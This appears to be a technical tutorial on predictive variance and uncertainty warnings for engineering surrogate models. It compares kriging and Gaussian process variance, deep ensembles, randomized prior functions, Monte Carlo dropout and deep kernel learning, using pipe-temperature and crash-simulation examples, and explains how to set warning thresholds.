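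*Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) compared predictive variance with squared error for the Heisenberg model of magnetism and for ARPES, a technique that studies the electrons light knocks out of a material. Each model learned from 2,000 points above a critical temperature and then made predictions below it, where the material behaves differently. Inside the training region, the variance estimated the squared error well. Below the transition, it was about ten times too small for the Heisenberg model and five times too small for ARPES, and the gap widened further below the transition. The variance still rose and fell with the error, so it showed which predictions were bad. For a warning, tracking the error matters much more than matching its size, provided that the threshold accounts for the underestimate.

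### The argument over the kriging variance

The calculation of 2.97 °C never used a reading, since with fixed settings the variance depends only on where the sensors are.

Computing the variance from sensor positions is useful for planning. Suryan and Tokekar (2019), in *Learning a Spatial Field in Minimum Time with a Team of Robots*, looked for the fewest soil measurements that would bring the variance below a chosen limit everywhere on a farm, and the quickest robot routes between them. They could work this out before a robot took its first sample. An engineer can likewise place the next sensor where the variance is highest.

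The variance is more doubtful as a measure of error, and geostatisticians have argued about it for decades under the name kriging variance. Goovaerts objects that five readings ranging from 1 to 10 and five ranging from 1 to 1,000 produce the same variance if the positions and covariance model are the same, although the second prediction ought to be far less reliable. In *Kriging Variance, Stationarity, and Cross-Validation*, a message to a geostatistics mailing list, Goovaerts (1998) added that the variance only shows that you should take more samples where there are few, which you don't need geostatistics to know. Journel and Rossi (1989) described it as a ranking of data configurations that depends on the variogram, the curve describing how fast readings diverge with distance.

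The geostatistician Pebesma, replying on the same list some years later, thought such critics had overstated their case. He considered the kriging variance a good measure of uncertainty as long as a second-order stationary model describes the data well, meaning that the mean is constant and the covariance depends only on the separation between points. He and Heuvelink had made this argument in *Is the ordinary kriging variance a proper measure of interpolation error?* (2002). He also objected to a popular alternative, conditional simulation, which draws many random surfaces that agree with the readings and measures their spread. If the surfaces are Gaussian and numerous enough, their spread equals the kriging variance but takes much more computation to obtain. He accepted that turning the variance into a confidence interval also requires assuming normality.

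Both sides accept the algebra but disagree about how often a single stationary model fits a whole site. The fit is hard to check on the pipe with five thermometers, because none of them measures the stretch around the bare flange.

There are several ways to make the variance depend on the readings. The smallest change is to fit the prior variance instead of fixing it at 25 °C². With readings of 80 and 76 °C, a mean of 78 °C and a length scale of 1 metre, the likelihood is highest for a prior standard deviation of 2.15 °C. With readings of 98 and 58 °C, it is highest for 21.5 °C. The chapter *Gaussian Process Regression* fits eight points from a sine wave of amplitude 5 with a prior standard deviation of 1. The predicted curve is almost perfect, but the true curve runs well outside the error band at the edges of the data. Fitting the prior variance corrects the error band. However, it multiplies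 the standard deviation by the same factor everywhere, so the readings can't make one part of the pipe look riskier than another.

Goovaerts suggests rescaling the variogram locally so that its ceiling matches the variance of the readings around each query. In *Comparison Between Kriging Variance and Interpolation Variance as Uncertainty Measurements*, da Rocha and Yamamoto (2000) compared the two using data from about 7,000 drillholes at a Brazilian iron mine. Their interpolation variance measures how much the readings used for an estimate differ among themselves. They judged that it measures local scatter adequately and that the kriging variance does not. *GP-Recipe* (2025), on numerical methods for fluid flow, cites work that scales the variance by the local gradient of the data, which would widen the interval around a shock wave.

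These corrections suit a mine with thousands of holes better than a pipe with five thermometers. A measure based on how much the nearest readings disagree can be close to zero when they happen to agree, however far away they are, so it can fail to warn that sensors are missing. For sparse sensors, it is safer to keep the distance-based variance and use a nonstationary kernel, whose length scale or prior variance changes from place to place. An operator who knows that there is a flange at 5 metres can shorten the length scale there, which raises the variance around the flange. Without that knowledge, there must be enough readings near the flange to learn the local length scale.

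### A length scale that hides the gap

The second column of the two-thermometer table shows that doubling the length scale from 1 to 2 metres cuts the standard deviation at 1 metre from 2.97 to 0.87 °C. The smaller figure is correct if the true temperature varies on a scale of 2 metres. But if the temperature curve is a random draw from the process with the 1-metre scale and the operator uses 2 metres by mistake, the typical error of the prediction at 1 metre is 2.97 °C, the same to two decimals as with the right scale. The stated uncertainty there is therefore 3.4 times too small. At 3 metres, the typical error is 4.7 °C and the stated uncertainty is 1.94 °C.

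Readings from two thermometers would not reveal the mistake. With readings of 80 and 76 °C, a mean of 78 °C and a prior standard deviation of 5 °C, the likelihoods of the two length scales differ by less than 0.2%, but fitting software would still return a value for the length scale.

More readings help, but they can also push the length scale up. In *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions*, Pramanick and Karvonen (2026) studied noise-free readings of a fixed function of one variable. They proved that if the function is smoother than the squared-exponential kernel assumes, the fitted length scale grows without limit as readings accumulate. This holds for both maximum likelihood and leave-one-out cross-validation, which picks the settings that best predict each reading from the others. The growth can be slow. For one class of functions, the guaranteed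 minimum is proportional to √(log *n*), which rises only 1.7-fold between 10 and 1,000 readings. A long length scale is reasonable if the function is equally smooth everywhere. But if all the thermometers on a pipe sit on well-insulated stretches, the length scale is fitted to those smooth parts and the model then applies it to the flange.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed* (2022) proves that when noise-free readings all differ from the assumed mean by the same amount, the fitted length scale is infinite and the predictive variance is zero. For example, if both thermometers read 78 °C and the operator has assumed a mean of 75 °C, the model would predict 78 °C along the whole pipe with zero variance. The paper recommends that software check for such data and raise an error.

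Karvonen and Oates put much of the blame on the squared-exponential kernel. Its random curves are analytic, meaning that the values on any short stretch determine the whole curve, so a Gaussian process with this kernel treats a cluster of sensors in one place as information about everywhere else. In one of their examples, the training inputs filled a small square in the corner of a domain sixteen times its area. Under the squared-exponential kernel, the variance was essentially zero on a neighbouring square of the same size that contained no data. They argue that fitting the length scale can't fix this, because a shorter one only slows the collapse of the variance.

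Five sensors on the pipe are enough to show the effect. With noise-free thermometers every half metre from 0 to 2 metres and a length scale of 2 metres, the standard deviation at 3 metres, one metre past the last thermometer, drops from 1.94 to 0.21 °C. Instrument noise would make the drop smaller, but a deterministic simulator has none.

They recommend a Matérn kernel as the default, with smoothness parameter 3/2 or 5/2. Its random curves can be differentiated only a limited number of times, so distant readings lose their grip. For the 3/2 version the formula is

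$$k(d) = \tau^2\left(1 + \frac{\sqrt{3}\,d}{\ell}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{\sqrt{3}\,d}{\ell}\right)$$

where *d* is the distance between two points. With the original two thermometers and a 2-metre length scale, it gives standard deviations of 2.06 °C at 1 metre and 3.03 °C at 3 metres, against 0.87 and 1.94. However many noise-free thermometers the operator packs between 0 and 2 metres, the figure at 3 metres never falls below 2.5 °C. For a warning that is supposed to rise away from sensors, this one change is probably worth more than any refinement of the fitting.

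A length scale that is too short is easier to notice than one that is too long. *ALABI* (2026) fitted a Gaussian process to computed values of a log-likelihood, using simulated inputs and no physical sensors. With the length scale allowed to range from 0.1 to 10, it settled between about 1.6 and 3.2, and the predictions were smooth and well constrained. With the range restricted to between 0.0001 and 0.01, the predictions oscillated strongly and the uncertainty bands became much wider. A warning based on the second fit would go off nearly everywhere, so users would soon question it, whereas a warning that rarely goes off because the length scale is too long would give them little reason to check.

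The length scale therefore needs sensible limits, especially an upper one, which can come from a physical argument. For example, if bare flanges disturb the wall temperature over about half a metre, a fitted length scale of 4 metres describes only the insulated stretches. It also helps to map the variance with both the fitted length scale and half of it, and check whether the gap appears on only one of the maps.

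Enough held-out data can also expose a bad kernel. Ngom generated a rough curve from a Matérn 3/2 process and fitted it with a squared-exponential kernel. The predicted curve stayed fairly close to 80 held-out points. Ngom computed the Mahalanobis distance, which adds up the squared errors after scaling them by the predicted variances and correlations. If the kernel were right, the distance would be around 80, and a value as high as the observed 129 would occur by chance about four times in ten thousand. Checking only the average error would probably have missed the problem.

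### Settings treated as known

The formula for *V* takes the length scale, prior variance and noise as given. In practice the operator estimates them from the same few readings, and the formula does not include the uncertainty in those estimates. Suryan and Tokekar note that the variance equals the mean squared error only if these settings are known.

Den Hertog, Kleijnen and Siem proved in *The Correct Kriging Variance Estimated by Bootstrapping* (2004) that the usual formula underestimates the variance on average when it uses fitted settings. Kleijnen and Mehdad (2013) explain that the prediction is a weighted sum of the readings, and that fitting makes the weights depend on the readings too. The prediction is then no longer linear in the readings, so the formula no longer gives its variance.

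The proposed correction is a parametric bootstrap. It draws artificial values from the fitted process at the sensor positions and the query point, refits the settings to the artificial readings, predicts the value at the query point and records the squared error against the artificial value drawn there. The average over many repetitions estimates the variance, including the error from fitting the settings. Kleijnen and Mehdad prefer conditional simulation, which keeps the prediction at each original input equal to the value observed there.

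The later article *Classic Kriging versus Kriging with Bootstrapping or Conditional Simulation* compared the methods and concluded that practitioners may ignore the bias, because the classic formula gives acceptable confidence intervals. That conclusion is less reassuring for a handful of sensors in fixed positions, because it comes from simulation experiments, where an analyst chooses the inputs and can spread them out. There is also some theoretical reassurance about getting the covariance slightly wrong, but it applies to observations that become increasingly dense within a fixed region. Stein and Handcock, who worked on such results, remark that additional sampling of this kind is rare in practice and that the theory has to be judged at the sample sizes people actually have.

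The two-thermometer pipe shows how large the omission can be. A full Bayesian treatment gives each setting a probability and averages over them. The readings barely distinguish a length scale of 1 metre from one of 2 metres, so an operator who began by thinking them equally likely should still think so. The combined variance is the average of the two variances plus the variance between the two predictions. At the 1-metre position, both models predict 78 °C, so the combined variance is (8.80 + 0.76)/2 = 4.78 °C² and the standard deviation is 2.19 °C. At the 3-metre position, where the predictions differ by about 1.5 °C, the standard deviation is 3.20 °C. If the software had settled on a length scale of 2 metres, the operator would have seen standard deviations of 0.87 °C at the first position and 1.94 °C at the second.

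## Getting a variance from a neural network

Computing a Gaussian process variance requires inverting a matrix with one row per training point, and the work grows with the cube of the number of points. The computation is negligible for five thermometers but impractical for thousands of simulated cars, each with a whole field of pressures over its surface. A kernel on raw car shapes would also need a sensible measure of distance between shapes. Engineers therefore fit neural networks to such data, but an ordinary network returns a prediction without a variance.

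Some newer surrogates draw random outputs for each query, so their outputs do have a spread. But Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret (2026) point out in *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* that the samples from one such model stay close together even when the input is unfamiliar. Three other procedures for getting a variance are common.

### Several networks trained on the same data

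A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, each trained separately on the same task. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, give the recipe:

1. Build a network with two outputs, a mean μ and a variance σ².
2. Make *M* copies, each with different random starting weights. Their default is five.
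3. Train each copy on the full dataset, in its own random order, to minimise ½ log σ² + (*y* − μ)²/(2σ²). The first term discourages a large variance, and the second discourages errors that are large relative to the stated variance.
4. Run all *M* copies on each query and combine their outputs.

The combined variance is

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2(x) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\mu_m(x)-\bar{\mu}(x)\right)^2$$

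where μ̄ is the average of the *M* means. The first term is the residual variance, and the second is the epistemic variance. An ensemble of five therefore costs five trainings, and five evaluations for every query.

Suppose five networks predict 75.8, 75.9, 76.0, 76.1 and 76.2 °C at the 2-metre thermometer on the pipe, and 60, 62, 63, 64 and 66 °C at 10 metres. The epistemic standard deviation is 0.14 °C at 2 metres and 2.0 °C at 10 metres. Tangsali and colleagues cite the rule that a standard deviation estimated from *S* independent normal samples has a relative error of about 1/√(2(*S* − 1)), which is 35% for five networks. The 2.0 °C could therefore easily have come out as 1.3 or 2.7 °C.

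Many engineers skip the variance output, train several ordinary networks and report only the spread of the networks' predictions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested this shortcut on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve and found that it worked worse than learning the variance. Training each network on a random resample of the data, which contains on average 63% of the distinct points, made their results worse.

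*Continually learning neural-operator surrogate for three-dimensional airborne electromagnetic Bayesian inversion* (2026) argues that the variance of a surrogate used in geological surveys should rise outside the training region. The data pull all the networks to the same output inside that region, but each network extrapolates on its own outside it.

But the networks share a design, an activation function and a dataset, and differ only in their starting weights and the order of the data, so they may well extrapolate alike. Two of the networks in Kumar's settlement test gave nearly the same wrong answer despite having different activation functions, so an ensemble of them would have had a small spread and an error of nearly 40 mm. The drift that Kang and colleagues found is also a problem, because if every member drifts towards the same constant, their predictions converge and the variance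 falls as the input becomes less familiar, when it should rise.

Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) note in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that an ensemble inherits any error its members share. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) notes that random starting weights and shuffled data make the members differ enough on some problems but not on others. Some methods for training an ensemble in less time make its members even more alike.

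### A fixed random function for each network

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a remedy for ensembles that agree too much. Each member gets a second network with random weights that training never changes. The member's prediction is the sum of the two:

$$\hat{y}_k(x) = f_k(x) + p_k(x)$$

Training adjusts only *f*ₖ so that *f*ₖ + *p*ₖ fits the data. Osband and colleagues also add a little random noise to the data or resample it. At the training inputs, *f*ₖ has to compensate for *p*ₖ, so all the members agree. Away from those inputs, the data don't constrain *f*ₖ in this way, so the members' predictions differ because their random functions differ.

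Suppose a linear surrogate predicts wall temperature as *a* times position plus *b* times outdoor wind speed, and the operator took every training record on a calm day, with wind speed zero. The data then contain no information about *b*. In an ordinary ensemble, weight decay, a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero, sets *b* to zero in every member, so wind adds no variance to the predictions. If each member also includes a fixed random function, member *k* has its own random wind coefficient *b*ₖ. The penalty applies only to the trainable part, so the sum of the two keeps *b*ₖ, and the predictions diverge as wind speed rises above zero.

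For linear models with normally distributed noise, Osband and colleagues proved that this procedure draws exact samples from the Bayesian answer. There is no such proof for deep networks, and the paper's evidence for them comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. On a family of problems with one rewarding sequence of up to 60 moves, they compared three kinds of ensemble: a plain one, one that pulled the weights towards random values, and one with fixed random functions. Only the last kept learning as the sequences grew longer. This is good evidence that the spread persists in unvisited places, but it doesn't show that the spread matches the size of a surrogate's error.

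The scale of the random functions corresponds to the prior standard deviation of a Gaussian process. The user has to choose it, and if it is far too small, the ensemble behaves like an ordinary one.

### One network with units switched off

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of a network's units to zero at each step, so that the network doesn't come to rely on any one of them. Normally all the units are on when the network makes predictions. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed leaving dropout on, running the query *T* times with different random selections, and computing

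$$V(x) = \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(f_t(x)-\bar{f}(x)\right)^2$$

where *f*ₜ is the prediction on run *t*, *f̄* is the average prediction, and 1/τ is a constant noise variance. This takes one training, and the extra cost comes at query time. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 runs for their plots but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate. Tangsali and colleagues used 20.

They argued that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, which is several Gaussian processes stacked in layers. If so, the spread of the predictions should grow away from the data, as a Gaussian process's variance does. They tested this on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. None of their models could continue the yearly cycle past the end of the data, but the ReLU network's spread widened there, which at least signalled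 a problem. The tanh network's spread stayed bounded.

The formula does not compare the query with the training inputs. Osband and colleagues proved that, at a fixed dropout rate, the spread is the same whether the network trains on one copy of a dataset or a thousand. A Gaussian process fitted to noisy thermometer readings would be much more tightly constrained by a thousand copies of them.

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, found a more specific problem in gaps. Take a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit *i* computes *aᵢx* + *cᵢ*, replaces a negative result with zero, and passes it on with weight *wᵢ*. Switching hidden units off at random makes the weights *wᵢ* random and independent of each other but leaves *aᵢ* and *cᵢ* fixed. The spread is therefore

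$$V_{\text{dropout}}(x) = \sum_i \operatorname{Var}(w_i)\,\max(0,\,a_i x + c_i)^2$$

Each term is zero on one side of some point and half of a parabola on the other. This shape is convex, meaning that between any two of its points it never rises above the straight line joining them. A sum of convex curves is also convex. The variance at the bare flange, 5 metres along the pipe, therefore can't exceed the larger of the variances at the thermometers at 3 and 7 metres, however the network is trained.

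The same formula explains why the variance grows beyond the data, since the parabolas keep rising. But they rise because of where the units switch on, not directly because there are no thermometers there.

The dropout approximation causes this flaw, since exact Bayesian inference doesn't have it. When Foong and colleagues ran near-exact inference on the same kind of network, the variance was markedly larger between two clusters of data than at the clusters. They also proved that dropout networks with two or more hidden layers can represent almost any pattern of variance, including an increase between clusters. In their experiments with related approximations, though, training deeper networks often failed to produce this increase.

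### Dropout inside a gap and beyond the data

*Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) reports the most direct recent test. The data came from a made-up function of one variable, a sine wave plus a random parabola, sampled between −1.3 and 1.3 but not between −0.5 and 0.5. There are no physical sensors, but the layout resembles the pipe, with a wide gap in the middle and an open end on each side. The datasets had 15, 50 or 150 points, with noise of standard deviation 0.05 or 0.2.

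Three models were fitted to each dataset. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 15%. The Gaussian process had a squared-exponential kernel. The Bayesian neural network used a slow sampling method that comes close to exact inference. The settings were tuned once and then kept fixed.

All three models became more accurate with more data, including in the gap. The 95% intervals of the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network widened in the gap and past the ends of the data. The dropout intervals had nearly the same width everywhere, and in places they were narrower away from the data than beside it. Raising the noise to 0.2 widened the dropout intervals by about the same amount everywhere.

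A two-dimensional version of the comparison used a field with rapid ripples inside a central circle and training points only outside it. The network needed 10,000 points to fit the outer region about as well as the Gaussian process did with 500. Inside the circle, the Gaussian process's variance rose, but the dropout variance stayed flat even though the errors there were large.

On this problem, the useful signal came from retraining, and dropout added little. Djupskås and colleagues retrained the dropout network from different random starting weights. Each network had the same flat variance, but their predicted curves differed, mostly where data were scarce. Over 100 retrainings, the mean squared error averaged 0.384 with a standard deviation of 0.156. Pooling the predictions from several retrainings made the intervals widen in the gap and beyond the data. Pooling networks trained without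 dropout, which amounts to a plain deep ensemble, matched the Bayesian models even more closely.

Djupskås and colleagues used small networks and artificial problems, and they say that rejecting the method altogether would take more experiments. Gal and Ghahramani, using networks with four or five layers of 1,024 units, did see the spread widen past the end of the carbon dioxide data. The width and depth of the network may explain the difference, but neither study tested that. Anyone using dropout variance as a warning should at least delete a block of training data, retrain, and check that the variance rises there.

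### A Gaussian process on learned features

Another approach keeps the Gaussian process and has the network supply the distance. The layers before the output turn an input *x* into a list of features φ(*x*), and a Gaussian process takes over from there, with a kernel that compares features:

$$V(x) = \bar{k}(\phi(x),\phi(x)) - \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}\left(K+\sigma_n^2 I\right)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x)$$

This is the variance formula from the pipe example, with φ(*x*) in place of position. The entries of **k**(*x*) are covariances between the query's features and those of each training input. This method is called deep kernel learning.

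With a large dataset, the software replaces the training points with a much smaller set of artificial ones, called inducing points, and adjusts their positions during training. For *n* training points and *m* inducing points, the work falls from the order of *n*³ to *m*²*n*. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, describe how to train such a model:

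1. Pass a random subset of the training data through the untrained network.
2. Group the resulting features into *m* clusters and put an inducing point at the centre of each.
3. Set the starting length scale to the average distance between those features.
4. Train the network, the inducing points and the kernel settings together.

On a standard set of photographs, the method needed only ten inducing points and ran 3% slower than an ordinary network. The model is trained once and evaluated once per query, and its variance is free of the sampling noise that affects a small ensemble.

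The variance should rise away from the data for the same reason as on the pipe. This is the only one of the three procedures whose formula includes a distance from the training data. But that distance is between features, and their positions depend on the network.

### When unfamiliar inputs get familiar features

On the two-thermometer pipe with the 1-metre length scale, the standard deviation at 10 metres was 5.00 °C. Suppose a network maps position to a single feature, keeping the thermometers at 0 and 2 but placing the 10-metre point at 1.9. The formula then gives 0.48 °C, which is correct for a point at 1.9 but does not show that the pipe position was 10 metres.

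This is called feature collapse, and van Amersfoort and colleagues traced part of it to the training objective. An ordinary Gaussian process can reduce the likelihood's penalty on flexibility, −½ log det *C*, only by changing its settings. A network can also reduce it by moving the features of the training points closer together, which shrinks the determinant of the covariance matrix *C*. For two noise-free points with the same reading and a prior variance of 1, raising the correlation from 0.14 to 0.99 shrinks the determinant from 0.98 to 0.02 and raises the likelihood at least sevenfold. The network can therefore raise the likelihood by discarding differences between inputs, and an unfamiliar input may differ from the training data in exactly those respects.

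Van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrated the effect with two clusters of points on a plane. An unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a line, which put a point far from both clusters on top of one of them. In a larger test, they trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles and checked whether the variance identified pictures of house numbers as unfamiliar. They measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. An unconstrained model scored 0.498, no better than chance, although it classified 93.6% of the familiar photographs correctly. A version constrained to preserve distances in its features scored 0.959. The two versions also used different network designs, so the constraint may not explain all of the improvement.

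*The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2021) reports that training the network and the Gaussian process together can also overfit worse than an ordinary network. It recommends a fully Bayesian treatment, and *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2025) lists other ways to fit the model, such as training the network first and then freezing it. Freezing removes the incentive to squash the features while fitting the Gaussian process, but it can't recover differences between inputs that the network already discarded because they didn't help predict the training outputs.

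The usual remedy is to limit how much the network can distort distances. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), a tutorial, describes a two-sided limit. A lower bound stops different inputs from collapsing together, and an upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing drastic changes in the features. Many current networks consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction *g*(*x*) to its input. If *g* stretches distances by a factor of at most *c*, with *c* below 1, then the output φ(*x*) = *x* + *g*(*x*) satisfies

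$$(1-c)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert \;\le\; (1+c)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Liu and colleagues' spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) uses this idea. At every training step it rescales the weights so that no layer stretches distances beyond a set limit, and it replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process. It did better than other single-network methods on image and language classification. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), the first paper on the method, reports that it adds only a little computation per query.

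The guarantee weakens with depth because the bounds multiply from block to block. With *c* = 0.5 and ten blocks, it ensures only that the features preserve about a thousandth of the original distance. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) notes that most researchers get better results with *c* above 1, where the lower bound no longer holds. It also shows that, under mild conditions, residual blocks preserve distances between smoothed versions of their inputs, so two inputs that differ only in fine detail, such as a sharp new edge on a car surface, may still end up close together.

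SNGP can also fail to warn of extrapolation when the training set is large. It approximates the Gaussian process with a fixed number of random cosine functions, so with enough data in any region, its variance becomes small everywhere. van Amersfoort and colleagues trained it on a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the data. Its interval in the gap was wide with 1,000 points, but with a million it was as narrow as the interval beside the data. Their own model, which uses inducing points, kept a similar width in the gap at both sizes. Surrogates of large simulations learn from very many mesh points, so inducing points look like the safer choice.

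### Ten networks against dropout on a bumper beam

*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (Chavare, 2026) compared an ensemble and dropout on a problem closer to engineering practice, a steel bumper beam hitting a barrier. Each training input is a simulated design defined by the thicknesses of the beam's two parts. Chavare ran 90 simulations with the thicknesses spread evenly over a range of ±30%, trained on 85 and held out five. The network predicted how far every point on the beam moved at each of 101 time steps.

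Both methods used the same network design, data and number of passes through the data. The ensemble had ten members, which differed in their starting weights and data order. The dropout network used concrete dropout, which learns a dropout rate for each layer during training. The rates all started at 0.10 and ended between 0.078 and 0.143. Chavare ran each query 50 times.

The test used one point on the front face, which moves about 180 mm in the crash. For each method, Chavare drew a band of two standard deviations either side of the mean prediction and calculated the share of time steps at which the simulated displacement fell inside it. A calibrated band should cover about 95% of the time steps. The dropout band covered 100% in all five runs.

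| Held-out run | Dropout: error (%) | Dropout: band width (mm) | Ensemble: error (%) | Ensemble: band width (mm) | Ensemble: coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.82 | 14.49 | 2.37 | 2.43 | 5 |
| 37 | 3.35 | 14.33 | 2.50 | 3.67 | 6 |
| 5 | 4.86 | 12.56 | 2.97 | 11.06 | 67 |
| 33 | 4.99 | 14.12 | 3.06 | 11.09 | 67 |
| 83 | 5.50 | 15.27 | 3.56 | 10.01 | 65 |

The ensemble was more accurate, with an average error of 2.89% against 4.50%, but its bands covered only about 42% of the outcomes. In runs 16 and 37, the ten networks' predictions were within a few millimetres of each other and wrong in the same direction, so the true curve lay almost entirely outside the band.

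The wider bands in the other three runs came mostly from a single bad network. Nine of the ten networks had errors between 2.45% and 2.50%, but the tenth trained poorly and had an error of 6.69%. If nine networks agree exactly and one differs from them by a distance *D*, the standard deviation is 0.3*D* and the full band is 1.2*D* wide, so one network about 9 mm from the rest is enough to produce an 11 mm band. If the tenth network had trained well, the coverage would probably have been even lower.

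Part of the shortfall comes from how Chavare built the ensemble. Its members had no variance output, so the band contained only the disagreement between them and omitted the residual variance that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues include. The dropout band also omitted this variance but was still wide enough. That may not hold for other problems, since on car shapes Tangsali and colleagues found that the uncorrected dropout spread fell even further below the actual errors than the ensemble's spread did.

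Chavare concludes that dropout is the better-calibrated method, which is fair for the width of the bands on this beam. For a warning, though, the width also has to increase with the error. The dropout bands were all between 12.6 and 15.3 mm wide, and the narrowest belonged to a run with a middling error. Over the five runs, the rank correlation between width and error is 0.2 for dropout and 0.7 for the ensemble, although the one bad network raises both the ensemble's error and its width. Five runs are too few to rely on either figure, and the 101 time steps within a run are not independent tests. Still, the almost constant dropout bands resemble the flat variance that Djupskås and colleagues found, except that here they were wide enough to always cover the truth.

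This test measures the width of the bands on held-out runs. It doesn't test extrapolation, because the five runs came from the same sampling plan as the other 85. Chavare gives 2.6 mm as the upper limit on the thickness of one part, but lists values of 2.62 to 2.79 mm for runs 5, 33 and 83, the three with wide ensemble bands. If those figures are right, the ensemble's spread rose just past the edge of the data, but they may equally be a mistake in the table.

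Dropout took 2.6 hours to train on a modest graphics processor, while the other method took about ten hours on a faster one. But dropout needed 50 evaluations per query, compared with ten for the other method.

### What speaks for each method

A deep ensemble is the safest starting point for flagging queries where training data are missing, if there is enough compute to train several networks. Adding fixed random functions takes little extra compute and helps when the members agree suspiciously well. A Gaussian process on learned features suits applications that need fast queries, provided that someone has checked for feature collapse. The main argument for dropout is that a network that already uses it needs little change to produce a variance.

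| Method | Trainings | Evaluations per query | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 | Simple; usually more accurate than one network; retraining exposes differences where data are scarce | Members can share an error; a spread from five networks is noisy |
| Ensemble with fixed random functions | 5 to 10 | 5 to 10, plus the random networks | Members keep differing where data give no constraint; exact for linear models | The user must choose the scale; the evidence comes from reinforcement learning |
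| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 10 to 50 | Cheapest to add; covered every outcome on the bumper beam | No comparison with the training inputs; variance can stay flat in gaps and beyond the data |
| Gaussian process on learned features | 1 | 1 | Distance from data is part of the formula; no sampling noise | Feature collapse can hide an unfamiliar input; harder to train |

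## Setting a warning threshold and acting on it

All of these methods return a variance for every query. An engineer still has to decide how high is too high, and what to do then. That takes five steps:

1. Decide whether a warning applies to a whole case or to one place in a field.
2. Choose epistemic or total variance.
3. Compute the resulting score on held-out data.
4. Set the threshold, either from a tolerated rate of false warnings or from a limit on error.
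5. Decide what follows a warning.

### What the warning applies to

The pipe's operator wants to know which positions to distrust, so each position needs its own warning. For a simulated car, the engineer often has to decide whether to use the prediction at all, which requires reducing thousands of standard deviations to one score. Tangsali and colleagues use the mean over the car's surface. The mean is stable, but it responds weakly to local increases. If the standard deviation is five times its usual value on 1% of the surface, the mean rises by only 4%. A high percentile of the standard deviations reacts more strongly.

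Outputs with different units or typical sizes also need rescaling before averaging. Tangsali and colleagues fit a separate calibration factor for pressure and for each component of friction. In the crash study, they fit one for each time step.

Warnings for single points are more useful for drawing a map than for making a decision. The crash mesh has 384,862 nodes, so a threshold that 5% of ordinary points exceed would flag about 19,000 nodes in an ordinary crash.

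Sometimes the planned response determines whether to apply the threshold to each grid cell or to the whole run. In *Hybrid Neural World Models*, Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026) trained surrogates for a chemical reaction front, a gas flow with shock waves and a bouncing ball. Their score is the difference between two predictions of the same later state, one made in a single jump and one in two jumps of half the length, rather than a variance. For the front and the gas flow, this gives a value in every grid cell, but they average the values and hand the whole run to the solver if the average is too high. A solver that took over only part of the domain would need special treatment at the boundary, and each cell of the network's prediction depends on many other cells anyway. They keep the map of cell values for viewing.

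A warning about missing data should use epistemic variance. A warning about the size of the error should also include residual variance that comes from model error, as in a surrogate of a deterministic simulator, but not thermometer noise, which doesn't affect the temperature of the wall.

### From held-out scores to a threshold

The engineer next computes the score for cases that the model did not train on, exactly as the deployed system will. With five networks, for example, dividing the sum of the squared deviations by four instead of five raises every standard deviation by 12%, which is enough to spoil a threshold set under the other convention.

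It is worth checking at this stage that the score correlates with the error. *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (2026) trained ensembles of five networks to predict how the chemical make-up of gas in space changes over time, using four network designs on four datasets. The correlation between spread and error was between 0.51 and 0.82 for the two designs built from plain fully connected layers, and between −0.02 and 0.43 for the two that first compress the chemical state. In the worst case, the networks' predictions differed on average by only 0.008 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, while their average error was 1.91, equivalent to a factor of about 80, so no threshold on that spread would be useful.

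If the score tracks the error, the simplest way to set a threshold is to choose a tolerable rate of false warnings. For a 5% rate, the engineer uses the 95th percentile of the held-out scores, so that about one familiar case in twenty triggers a warning. A few of those cases will have large errors, so not every warning will be false. The precision of the rate depends on the number of held-out cases. With 100, the true rate on similar cases will usually be between 3% and 7%. With eight, the number of validation runs in the crash study, the highest available threshold is the largest score, and on average one ordinary run in nine would exceed it.

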